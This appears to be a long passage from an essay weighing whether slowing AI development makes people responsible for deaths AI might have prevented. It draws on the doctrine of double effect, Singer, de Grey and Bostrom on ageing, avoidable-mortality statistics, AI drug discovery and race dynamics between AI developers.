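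### Intending a death and foreseeing it

Most supporters of a slowdown don't intend anyone to die of cancer. If a university found a cure without AI on the day a pause began, these supporters would be delighted, and the pause would still serve its purpose. By contrast, a drug company that blocks a rival's cure because it sells painkillers to the dying has a plan that works only if patients stay ill.

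The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in philosophy, holds that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it, as a goal or as a means, than when he only foresees it. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. The first bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby, while the second bombs the homes themselves because he wants the deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. Many people think the first pilot may sometimes be justified and the second never is.

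Foreseeing a death can be enough for murder. A man who hides a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may hope that the passengers somehow survive, but he is a murderer if they don't. English courts had trouble stating a rule that would cover him without covering everyone who takes a risk. The House of Lords settled it in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that it could find an intention to do serious harm if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter. If a defendant wasn't aiming at death or serious injury, a jury may find intention only if one of them was virtually certain to follow and the defendant knew it. Lord Steyn thought the judge's words had "blurred the line between intention and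 recklessness", according to Legum's *R v. Woollin*, a summary for law students.

The test is not needed when someone aims to kill. Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, which accompanies a criminal law textbook, gives the example of a man who acts in order to kill a woman but thinks he will probably fail. He still intends her death. So a person who slowed AI because he wanted more people to die would have the intention required for murder, even if he doubted that slowing it would work.

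For everyone else, the answer depends on what they expect AI to do for medicine. Pierson, the AI researcher with the cancer mutation, doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, so she doesn't foresee many deaths from a slowdown. Amodei comes much closer to foreseeing them, because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, and he still wants an extra year or two. The accusation of knowingly letting people die therefore best fits the opponents who agree most with accelerationists about what AI can do. But even Amodei wouldn't meet the *Woollin* test if he expects pacing to slow the riskiest work and leave medicine mostly unaffected.

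Governments also make choices that they know will lead to deaths. A transport minister who sets the motorway speed limit at 70 miles per hour instead of 50 can be almost certain that some people will die as a result. We don't call her a murderer, because letting millions of people travel faster is a respectable reason and she has weighed it against the risk. We might if she had raised the limit in return for a bribe. American law treats extreme recklessness in a similar way. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to a hospital is less reckless than one who speeds for fun. A senator who voted for a pause because she had studied the evidence and concluded that faster AI endangered millions of people wouldn't be reckless, but one who voted for it without asking about either the dangers or the cures might be.

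### Engels and "social murder"

Andreessen may have meant "murder" only as a moral charge. Friedrich Engels made a similar accusation against factory owners in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). He argued that society, by which he meant the ruling class, put workers in conditions where they were bound to die early, knew they would die, and let those conditions continue. He called this "social murder", a phrase he took from workers' newspapers. Nobody sees the murderer, he wrote, "because the death of the victim seems a natural one" and the offence is "more one of omission than of commission". A defender of Andreessen could say much the same of someone who dies of cancer during an AI slowdown.

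Engels did more to prove his charge. He reported that one person in 32 died each year in Liverpool, compared with one in 45 in England and Wales as a whole, and he cited doctors who traced typhus to crowded, badly ventilated courts. He also saw that murder requires knowledge, and he promised to prove that the ruling class had it by quoting official documents and the reports of Parliament and the government. The deaths he described had already happened, and dry houses and clean water already existed, whereas Andreessen is talking about future deaths from diseases that nobody can yet cure.

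Engels also blamed the ruling class of his day for putting the workers in those conditions and keeping them there "through the strong arm of the law", not just for failing to help them. A ban on advanced AI also uses the law, but it doesn't cause the cancers that faster AI might have cured.

Andreessen would be an unlikely ally for Engels. He lists socialism among his enemies, puts "social responsibility" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and complains that many of the ideas behind it derive from Communism. But if failing to prevent a foreseeable death is a form of murder, the term also covers a landlord who won't repair a damp flat where a child has asthma, and a legislature that leaves poor people without medical insurance. Andreessen could reply that poverty killed Engels's workers and economic growth rescued their grandchildren, so the real culprits are people who hold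 back growth. He quotes the economist Paul Collier as saying that lack of growth is "a kill-all". Growth certainly helped, but so did Parliament's laws on drains, water supply and factory hours, some of which passed despite manufacturers' warnings that they would hold industry back.

### The price of a mosquito net

People can prevent deaths today without waiting for AI. Peter Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were dying for lack of food and shelter. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer thought distance made no difference, so a refugee thousands of miles away has the same claim to help as the child. In *Rich and poor*, under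 the heading "The moral equivalent of murder?", Singer (1993) wrote that if letting someone die is not intrinsically different from killing, "it would seem that we are all murderers".

Saving a life costs less than many people expect. *Our Top Charities*, from the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the figure at about $5,500 for mosquito nets that protect people from malaria. A net costs about $6, but most people who get one would have survived without it. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough", but the comparison would hold unless they were wrong by a factor of hundreds.

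An investor who puts $55 million into an AI company could have saved about 10,000 people by buying malaria nets instead. If a preventable death is a form of murder, he is responsible for about 10,000 murders. He might answer that the AI company will save more lives in the end. But then he has allowed certain deaths now to prevent uncertain deaths later, and he accuses supporters of a slowdown of doing the same.

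A better reply for the accelerationist is that obstructing help is different from not giving it. Someone who doesn't buy mosquito nets leaves everyone else free to buy them, whereas people who ban AI are more like a customs officer who holds a shipload of nets in port through the malaria season. This reply works against Singer, because preventing a rescue is usually worse than failing to attempt one.

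But it narrows the accusation. A company that holds back its own model isn't obstructing anybody, so it can't be true on this ground that "any deceleration" is a form of murder. It also leaves other obstructions to explain. A patent lets a drug company stop rivals from selling cheap copies for years, and some patients who could have afforded a copy die without one. Defenders of patents say the profits pay for research, which saves more people later. That may be true, but this defence again accepts some deaths now to prevent more later.

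The closing of USAID, the American government's foreign aid agency, is an even harder case. The Vox article *Want to help save the most lives possible* cites a tracker that attributes roughly 600,000 deaths to the agency's collapse, though this figure comes from a model. An accelerationist could say that the government only stopped giving its own money, but that money was paying for treatments that existed and worked, for patients who already relied on them. If ending this aid was not murder, it is hard to say why delaying an undiscovered cure would be.

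### One vote for a moratorium

Political theorists call it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it. A ban on advanced AI would depend on campaigners, advisers, voters, and the legislators and president they elect. Suppose the US Senate passes a two-year moratorium by 60 votes to 40, and 1,000 people (an invented number, to keep the sums easy) die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time. How much blame belongs to one senator who voted yes?

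If a senator is one of 60 who vote for a measure that leads to 1,000 deaths, she might take an equal share of the blame, or about 17 deaths. But if 20 more senators had joined her, her share would have fallen to 12.5, though she would have done the same thing and the same people would have died. By this reasoning, a gang of murderers could reduce each member's guilt by recruiting more members. Courts instead hold that if ten people plan a murder and carry it out together, all ten are guilty of the whole murder.

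She might instead say that she made no difference, because the bill would have passed by 59 to 41 without her vote. The same is true of the other 59 senators, so if this excuses her, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible for a decision that led to 1,000 deaths. Singer responded to a similar excuse from people who gave nothing to the refugees because others gave nothing either. He thought he would obviously be no less obliged to pull a child out of a pond if other people were standing around doing nothing.

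Another way is to go by what she could have known beforehand. Suppose she thought her vote had a 5 percent chance of deciding the result. Voting yes then carried 5 percent of 1,000 deaths, or 50 expected deaths. The same chance applies to the moratorium's possible benefits. If it would prevent 3,000 expected deaths in an AI disaster, her vote prevented 150 of them, for an average net saving of 100 lives. Had she put her chance at only 1 percent, both numbers would have been a fifth as large, and voting yes would still have been right. A smaller chance of deciding the result reduces the expected harm and benefit in the same proportion, so it can't change whether the vote was right.

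This method fails when the result is certain. If 60 senators have promised in public to vote yes and will keep their word, neither she nor any other senator has any chance of deciding the outcome. They are responsible in that case because they acted together. Each of them meant the bill to pass and helped to pass it, so each has to answer for its foreseeable results, including the deaths. Unlike the gang's members, who all wanted someone dead, the senators wanted to delay a technology. If the danger justified the delay, sharing responsibility for the decision doesn't make any of them guilty.

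Blame can also differ between people who cast the same vote. A senator who read the evidence and believed the warnings deserves less blame than one who didn't believe them and voted yes to please a donor whose company was losing to its rivals. A party leader who pressed ten reluctant colleagues into voting yes has done more than either to pass the measure. An adviser with no vote who hid a report on promising cures may deserve more blame than all 60 senators.

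## Whether deaths from ageing count as preventable deaths

The senator's figure of 1,000 deaths was invented, and anyone trying to replace it with a real one would have to decide whether deaths from ageing count as preventable. Heart disease and cancer, which cause half of all deaths, mostly kill old people, and Bostrom's calculation depends on the larger hope that superintelligence would end ageing itself. Accelerationists can blame a slowdown for tens of millions of deaths a year if deaths from ageing count, but most of that total disappears if they don't.

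One reason not to count an 88-year-old woman's death from heart failure as preventable is that no doctor knew how to keep her alive. Another is that she had already had a long life. These reasons are largely independent. The first applies equally to a ten-year-old boy with an incurable brain tumour, and the second would apply to her even if the hospital had a cure and refused to give it to her.

### The share of deaths due to ageing

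A writer at dw2blog says he often hears people defend a rush to superintelligence by arguing that AI might kill us but ageing certainly will. He thinks some of them are reasoning that each day of delay causes around 100,000 extra deaths from ageing.

That figure goes back at least to Aubrey de Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, a paper he gave at a conference in 2005. De Grey is a biologist who studies ageing and campaigns to defeat it. He estimated that about 150,000 people died each day and that two-thirds of them died of causes that "young people essentially never die of", which he took to mean ageing. In rich countries, he thought the share was nearer 90 percent. Applying his two-thirds to the United Nations projection for 2026 gives about 116,000 deaths a day from ageing and 58,000 from everything else.

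He sorts deaths by cause but doesn't publish the classification. Alzheimer's disease is easy to classify. Pneumonia is harder because it kills babies as well as people of 90. Falls are also harder because a young person would usually survive them.

Another method is to estimate how many people would die if nobody aged. If everyone died at the rate Bostrom uses for healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year, a world of 8.3 billion would have about 5.8 million deaths a year instead of the projected 63.6 million. We could then attribute the other 57.8 million, or 91 percent, to ageing. But this overstates ageing's share, because it compares the whole world with the healthiest people in it. A baby's death from diarrhoea in Chad would be counted as a death from ageing. *“Moral obligation” or “a disaster for humanity and the planet?”* (Stephen Ginn, 2012), a doctor's article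 on life extension, put the toll from diseases of old age at 50 million a year, which falls between the two estimates.

Whichever method we use, a death from ageing can also be a death from something else. Suppose a man who has smoked since he was 16 dies of lung cancer at 68. He would probably have lived longer if he had never smoked, and also if his body had stayed 20 years old, so he counts towards both de Grey's 100,000 and the statistics on tobacco deaths. Ending ageing is therefore not the only way such deaths could have been prevented, and some could have been prevented without new science.

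### What official statistics mean by "preventable"

Governments already count avoidable deaths, but their counts leave out nearly all the deaths accelerationists have in mind. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, counts deaths before the age of 75 that better public health measures or medical care would have kept from happening at that stage. It calls a death "preventable" if public health measures could have averted it, usually by preventing the illness or injury, and "treatable" if good healthcare could have. For 2023 it estimates about 1.0 million avoidable deaths in the EU, of which 655,321 were preventable and 376,434 treatable. Where a disease fits both descriptions equally well, Eurostat splits the deaths equally between the two categories, as it does with the 145,689 deaths from ischaemic heart disease, the kind caused by blocked arteries.

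The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the same scheme and found over 3 million avoidable deaths in 36 countries in 2023. In 2017, when the figure was slightly lower, the OECD said these deaths made up more than a quarter of all deaths in its member countries.

The age limit is the less important restriction. A man who dies of a heart attack at 74 counts and a man who dies of one at 76 doesn't, though the same treatment might have saved either. The OECD describes the measure as a "starting point" for judging how well health systems work. A cut-off is reasonable in such a measure, but it doesn't mean that the older man couldn't have been saved or that his death didn't matter.

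The other restriction is that medicine must already be able to prevent the death. According to *Avoidable mortality*, a research paper on how statisticians measure these deaths, the concept covers deaths that a health system could avoid "given current medical knowledge and technology". The paper traces the idea to Rutstein, Berenberg and others, who in 1976 listed 91 conditions from which nobody should die if care is timely and effective. A death that only a future invention could have averted doesn't fit this definition at any age, which excludes both the boy with the brain tumour and the woman of 88.

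When Andreessen calls deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing", he uses "preventable" in a different sense from the statisticians. His sense is also in ordinary use, as when people say a flood was preventable because the town could have built a wall. But the statisticians can point to the treatment that a patient didn't get, while Andreessen has to show that the treatment would have existed.

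Many deaths could also be prevented with existing knowledge. In the official figures, adjusted for age, Latvia has 498.5 avoidable deaths per 100,000 people under 75 and Italy has 160.3. Matching Italy's rate would prevent about two-thirds of Latvia's avoidable deaths without new discoveries, though it would take money, better hospitals and probably less smoking and drinking.

### "Old age" in the WHO's classification

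Doctors around the world use codes from the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to record illnesses and causes of death. If the ICD listed ageing as a disease, people who want to cure ageing could say that their view had official medical support.

The WHO proposed an entry called "old age" for the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which came into use on 1 January 2022. The entry would replace "senility", a word that had become insulting, in a section for symptoms and findings that don't fit elsewhere. The draft also had a supplementary code that described "ageing-related" conditions as the result of "pathological processes".

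Specialists in the care of older people and many organisations objected to "old age" as a diagnosis in ICD-11. Rabheru, Byles and Kalache (2022) give the campaigners' account in *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*, and accept that the WHO never meant to call ageing a disease. The campaigners feared that a doctor who could write "old age" on a chart might stop looking for a treatable illness. A campaign in Brazil took the slogan "Old Age is Not a Disease". Kalache and a Brazilian colleague also warned that the code would distort statistics if doctors put it on death certificates, according to the University of Oxford's *ICD-11 and an argument about “old age”*. Latin American geriatricians argued in *Old age and the new ICD-11* that for many people old age isn't a health problem.

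After a meeting with the campaigners in October 2021, the WHO replaced "old age" with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", where intrinsic capacity means all the physical and mental abilities a person can draw on. Find-A-Code's *MG2A Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity*, which reproduces the January 2026 version, still uses the new term, lists "ageing" and "senescence" among its synonyms, and marks "old age" as deprecated.

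People who want to treat ageing disagreed about whether the change was a setback. The geneticist David Sinclair lamented it, and he and four others published a rebuttal arguing that the ICD should recognise advanced pathological ageing, as *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11* recounts. The International Longevity Alliance's *Aging is a medical target in ICD-11 with 2 codes* welcomed the new wording as better than "old age" for designing treatments whose effects researchers can measure. The sources also disagree about the supplementary code. *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11* says that the WHO left it unchanged, while Rabheru and colleagues say that the WHO changed "pathological" to "biological". They dealt with the WHO directly, so they are more likely to be right.

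Settling whether ageing is a disease probably wouldn't have proved anything about Andreessen's claim, because the answer doesn't determine whether anyone can stop ageing. Lifeguards prevent drowning every day, though it isn't a disease, and rabies is a disease that doctors can almost never stop from killing someone once the symptoms appear. The classification does affect research budgets and insurance payments, and perhaps how doctors treat their older patients.

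### A hundred thousand lives a day

De Grey thinks the death toll from ageing is a moral emergency. He argues that there is no difference between saving a life and extending one, because a lifeguard, like a doctor who slows ageing, only gives people the chance to live longer. In his view, anyone who worries about overpopulation or boredom in a world without ageing has to show that these problems are bad enough to justify refusing to save 100,000 people a day. In *Life extension, human rights, and the rational refinement of repugnance* (2005), he argued that healthy people have a right to carry on living.

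De Grey is right that saving a life only postpones death, but this is a problem for his count of lives saved. If saving a life just means adding years to it, we should count the years. A vaccine may give a newborn seventy more years, while a new heart drug may give a woman of 88 two. A tally of "lives saved" counts each as one, which is misleading by de Grey's own premise.

His argument also depends on an idea he calls longevity escape velocity. Suppose researchers learn to repair about half of the damage that builds up in the body with age. He estimates that this would give middle-aged people some 30 more years of healthy life. Treatments would improve in that time, so the same people could have a better repair next time, and another after that. If medicine always stayed ahead of the damage, they would never die of old age, and he expects they would live more than 1,000 years on average.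 Someone who died just before the first treatment arrived would therefore lose centuries of life.

De Grey admits that if the treatments added only 30 years, there might be a serious argument for spending the money instead on people in poor countries who die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. The claim that ageing is a far greater emergency than other causes of death therefore depends on later treatments improving fast enough to keep extending people's lives, not on the first 30 years. In 2005 he gave even odds of having the first treatments within about 25 years if the early research got enough money soon. Two years later he acknowledged that most specialists still thought ageing far too complex to postpone substantially within the lifetime of anyone then alive. Whether AI changes that forecast is a separate question.

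### A full life

Most of us don't react to a death at 90 as we do to a death at nine. In 2007 the online magazine Cato Unbound asked several writers to respond to de Grey. The political scientist Diana Schaub wrote in *Old People Are People Too* that before she agreed to "a whole lot more life" she would want to think about how more life relates to a good one. Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, opposed de Grey in a reply titled *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* (2007). Pijnenburg and Leget (2007), in *Who wants to live forever*, went further and called research that aims to extend the human lifespan morally unacceptable on grounds of justice, community and the meaning of life.

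The justice objection is the strongest of these against de Grey, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of how long a person should want to live. Bioethics Today's *Aging, Logic and Bioethics* makes a similar complaint, that many people in poor countries die of preventable disease before they have the chance to grow old. Arguments about meaning are much harder to apply to other people. If a treatment existed and the woman of 88 asked for it, the claim that a finite life is more meaningful would be a poor reason to refuse her. The Lifespan Research Institute, in a hostile review of an ethics paper that favoured forgoing such treatment, asked how a society that had it would make people die at 100.

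A more careful version of the view concerns fairness between people. On the "fair innings" argument, someone who would die before reaching a normal lifespan has a stronger claim on medical resources than someone who has already reached it, because they have not yet had a fair share of years. Bostrom separates this from what he calls the "full cup" view, that years beyond about seventy are worth much less to the person who lives them. Someone who accepts the fair innings argument can think that the woman of 88 loses a great deal by dying and still think that a child should be treated before her.

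Both views favour a slower approach to superintelligence. If it arrives early and kills everyone, children lose the lives they would otherwise have had, while 88-year-olds lose a few years. The people who would die waiting for a later arrival are mostly old. Bostrom concedes that on the full-cup view the best launch date would be significantly later than his models suggest.

One of Bostrom's replies is that a person's current age is a poor guide to how unlucky they are. Suppose a child of ten and a woman of twenty have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of treatment would let one of them live to fifty. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the child has the better claim just because he has had fewer years so far, since both will get thirty years without the dose and fifty with it. If anything matters here, it is the length of the whole life.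 By that measure, he suggests, the worst-off people in rich countries may be those now around 80. Centenarians have already lived longer, and today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress that comes too late for people of 80.

This argument holds only if the children live through those decades. A child who dies at ten in an AI disaster has had a far shorter life than someone who dies of old age, so anyone who thinks the danger is substantial can accept Bostrom's measure and still put the children first.

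What counts as a normal lifespan also changes over time. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, noted that life expectancy in the world's leading country had risen by about three months a year for 150 years, or more than 37 years in total. A death at 60 that once seemed to end a full life now seems early. If people came to live to 500, Bostrom says, fair innings would presumably rise to match, and those who died at 88 just before the change might look like the unluckiest generation in history. The full-cup view doesn't shift in this way, because on that view the value of extra years runs out at about seventy, however long other people live.

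Bostrom disputes the idea that a life is complete at about seventy. He argues that people judge life after that age by what old age is like now, with its pain, lost abilities, loneliness and fear of being a burden. Few people want many more years of that. But superintelligence is supposed to restore health as well as add time, and he asks why more years should stop being valuable to a healthy person with friends and plans just because that person has already lived seventy.

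He adds that even now the very old don't seem to agree that they have lived long enough. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated the patients' reluctance to trade time away. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

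That is good evidence against the idea that people past eighty place little value on their lives, and it should make younger people cautious about saying so. It is weaker evidence about the value of living for centuries, because the patients were thinking about one year, and someone can want another year without wanting a thousand. The second round could include only survivors, who may have valued life more from the start. Nobody asked the patients whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for extra time, which is closer to the choice that AI presents.

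### A bad death that is nobody's fault

Even if Bostrom is right that the woman of 88 loses as much as anyone could, it doesn't follow that somebody is to blame. A boy who died of diabetes in 1910 lost as much as a boy who dies of it today because his family can't afford insulin. But we can ask why the boy today didn't get insulin, which nobody could have given the first boy because it didn't reach patients until 1922.

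A nurse who smothers a 95-year-old patient commits murder even if the patient had only a week to live, and no court would accept the defence that the patient had already had a full life. So people who want to slow AI can't use the fair-innings argument as a general excuse, though it may affect which lives they should protect first if they can't protect everyone. If an effective treatment for ageing existed and a government banned it out of respect for the natural lifespan, the victims' age would not excuse the ban.

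Ginn writes that deaths from the diseases of old age "will be preventable deaths like any other". The future tense is right, because these deaths will become preventable only if somebody finds a treatment. Until then, people can be accused only of failing to look for one or of stopping others from looking, and that is wrong only if they have a duty to look or to let others look.

### Whether anyone can owe a cure

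De Grey believes that there is such a duty and that nearly everyone is breaking it. "Our inaction today costs lives," he wrote in 2007, because the sooner and harder people work on ageing, the sooner they will succeed. To those who say that any benefit is decades away, he answers that courts punish a murderer as severely for using a booby-trap bomb as for using a gun, although the bomb may go off long afterwards. The comparison shows that a long delay is no excuse, but the bomber planted something that kills, while people who never fund research on ageing have only failed to act. De Grey dismisses this difference by declaring action and inaction "morally indistinguishable". In his earlier paper he said that most ethicists reject the view that causing a bad outcome by inaction is less reprehensible than causing it by action. That claim is surprising, since many philosophers have defended the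 distinction.

A duty to support research doesn't need such a strong premise. It seems to follow from Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so with little sacrifice. If I ought to wade into a pond to save a child, then perhaps I ought to pay some tax towards finding out why children get leukaemia. But I can see the child in the pond and know that I can reach her, whereas money for research may produce nothing, and the same money would buy mosquito nets whose effect GiveWell can at least estimate. Singer's principle therefore gives me a reason to support research, but I have to weigh that against my reasons to do other good things, and a person who puts all her spare money into nets has done nothing wrong.

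Another argument for a duty to support medical research appeals to fairness. Almost everybody alive has benefited from past research, including trials in which volunteers took risks for strangers. Someone who accepts vaccines and antibiotics but won't help find the next ones seems to be free riding. But most of us already pay for research through taxes and the price of medicines. It is also unclear whom we owe, since many of the volunteers are dead and the people who would gain from new research are mostly not the people who helped us. The argument still gives people some reason to contribute a fair share, and perhaps to take part in a trial when asked. Once they have done that, they have done what fairness requires, even if no cure has been found.

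Neither argument establishes a duty to invent, because people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do, and nobody can guarantee a discovery. A government that has funded cancer research for fifty years without finding a cure for pancreatic cancer has not failed in its duty to the patients, since it owed them at most a serious attempt. Responsibility grows as the invention gets closer. A chemist who works out a formula that would save thousands of people, then burns his notes out of spite, is much more to blame than someone who never took up chemistry. But he already had the formula, and no AI company has a cure for ageing.

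Nor does a duty to do research include a duty to use the quickest method. Researchers could learn faster if they experimented on people without asking them, and some patients die because researchers don't do this. Hardly anyone blames those deaths on the rule requiring consent. Patients have no claim to be saved that way, just as the girl had no claim to be saved when the lifeguard could reach her only by driving through bathers. Someone who wants to slow AI can make the same argument against a method that endangers everyone without asking them. An accelerationist can still dispute the size of the danger, but the duty to support research doesn't settle how large it is.

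However, the duty puts some pressure on supporters of a slowdown, because it is much easier to meet when there are other ways to look for a cure. A senator who votes to pause the most capable models and to triple the budget for research on ageing has done about as much for the woman of 88 as anyone could reasonably ask. If the senator votes for the pause but cuts the budget, she has closed one route to a treatment and neglected the others, and it will be harder for her to say she wanted the patients to live.

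## How many deaths a slowdown would cause

A slowdown causes a patient's death only if AI would otherwise have led to a treatment that reached her in time. Somebody has to discover a drug, test it on cells and animals, then on patients, get it approved, manufacture it and deliver it. AI may speed up only some of these steps, and the AI that does may not be the kind that people want to slow.

### From a model to a medicine

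Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to analyse gene activity and pick out a protein called TNIK as a target, and another to design molecules to block it. The developers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a compound for the formal tests that come before human trials. They then ran a placebo-controlled trial in 78 healthy volunteers to test the drug's safety and how the body handled it.

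*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in 71 patients in China. Doctors randomly assigned the patients in equal numbers to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, while they kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were rare and included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. On average, this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. This is encouraging, because most existing treatments for scarred lungs aim only to slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show that the drug extends life.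 Larger trials still have to confirm that it works.

In this case AI was used before the human trials began. Suppose a company without AI would have needed four years to find a compound worth testing, and eight more for trials, approval and production. Cutting the four years to 18 months would bring the drug to patients after nine and a half years instead of twelve.

AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Suppose a company tests one drug after another, each test takes four years, and one in ten succeeds. It will need ten attempts on average, or 40 years. If AI raised the success rate to one in five, the average wait would fall to 20 years, even if each trial took just as long. Real companies test many drugs at once, so they would save less time. Rentosertib's developers say that earlier targets for pulmonary fibrosis had failed to produce effective treatments,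 so success with theirs would be good evidence for AI. But we can't estimate the success rate from one drug.

It is harder to see how AI could shorten trials that measure survival. To learn whether a drug keeps people alive for five years, doctors have to wait five years or rely on a quicker measure, such as lung capacity, that may not predict survival. In 2020 companies designed covid vaccines within weeks but needed most of the year to test them, even with governments working hard to speed up the process. Many people in poor countries then waited another year or more for a dose.

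A delay to a new drug leads to the same number of deaths whether the drug then reaches patients gradually or all at once. Suppose a drug could prevent a million deaths a year, and reaches another tenth of patients each year until everyone has it. If it arrives a year late, then for ten years a tenth of patients will lack a drug they would otherwise have had. That means 100,000 extra deaths a year and a million in all, the same total as if everyone had got the drug at once, a year late. But a delay in discovery leads to no extra deaths if something else would have held the drug up anyway. If the only factory that could make it won't be ready until 2040, patients will get it in 2040 whether researchers discover it in 2030 or 2031.

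Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. For patients to have those cures by 2031, either the drugs would have to be in human trials already or trials would have to become much shorter. Cures by 2036 are more plausible, provided AI makes most of the discoveries before the end of this decade. Rentosertib shows that a drug AI designs quickly can still need years of testing, though it can't refute a forecast about models that nobody has built yet.

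In Bostrom's main model, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds. But he thinks the systems that come just before it are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments must go through extensive trials and then need more time to reach enough people. If death rates change suddenly at that stage, he thinks they are more likely to rise, for example because people use AI to make new bioweapons or because it sets off a major war. He takes this as a reason to pass through that stage quickly, but someone who would rather not enter it yet could use the same forecast as a reason to slow down now.

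Because the chain is so long, a slowdown in 2027 might lead to deaths in the late 2030s and to none in 2027.

### Whether medicine needs the models that would be slowed

The podcast host Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today. She thinks current models alone could transform science and medicine. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause similarly argues that people could keep running existing AI while companies slowed the training of new models.

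If Rodriguez is right about current models, medical researchers have years of useful work to do with them, and a one-year slowdown might not hold the researchers back much. But models that can already do so much for medicine might do much more after another year of development. Her claim makes a slowdown look less harmful to patients, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmless.

Rentosertib is a better example for people who want a slowdown. Its developers found it with a system built for drug discovery, so a halt limited to the most capable general models might not have affected it. The effect would depend on how governments drafted the halt. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose limits the computation used in training, so it would stop a very large model of human proteins as well as a very large chatbot. According to the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, the American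 politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that goes further in one respect, by outlawing the construction of more AI computing power in the United States. Such a law would probably affect drug researchers, who need computing power too. A licence required only for the most capable general models would affect them much less.

Exempting medical tools from a slowdown would protect patients with cancer or lung disease better than people dying of old age. The hope of ending ageing rests mainly on superintelligence, which a slowdown is meant to postpone, so no exemption could preserve that hope without defeating the slowdown's purpose. An exemption is therefore less reassuring to accelerationists who expect larger benefits from AI.

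### When rivals carry on

In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez calls this admirable but warns that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In their open letter of July 2026, which thezvi reproduces, the employees likewise describe countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress.

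People usually mention this pressure to explain why nobody slows down. It also means that patients would lose little if one company did. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops for a year. The rival will reach the same point after about three months, so medical researchers will wait three months for a model of that quality instead of a year. The delay might be somewhat longer if the rival had been learning from the leader or works less urgently once the leader stops, and shorter if the leader's researchers join the rival.

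By the same reasoning, stopping alone adds little safety. This point is part of a dispute between two bloggers, thezvi and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop even if others race on. He opposes relying on it and wants people to work for a global pause while preparing for the possibility that they won't get one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi interprets him as arguing that much of our chance of surviving without a global pause depends on how well the companies still in the race handle safety. thezvi answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason not to. Neither position gives much support to the claim that a company that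 stops alone is killing patients.

Opponents of a national halt face a similar difficulty. The Free Beacon warns that a halt would let other countries surpass America's leading AI companies. It doubts that a treaty could prevent this, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if foreign companies carry on, they will also help find cures, and a cancer drug works equally well wherever it is discovered. These companies may be slower, and some patients would die because of the delay. Still, the more confident critics are that China would overtake America during a halt, the fewer deaths they can attribute to the halt.

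Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when two rival states would both pause. In their model, each state either races towards superintelligence, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses and makes development as safe as possible. Their choices depend mostly on how bad each thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with the value of winning.

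If both states fear it enough, both pause even without trusting each other. If neither fears it much, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At levels of fear in between, each state may be willing to pause only if it is confident that the other will, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to catch up.

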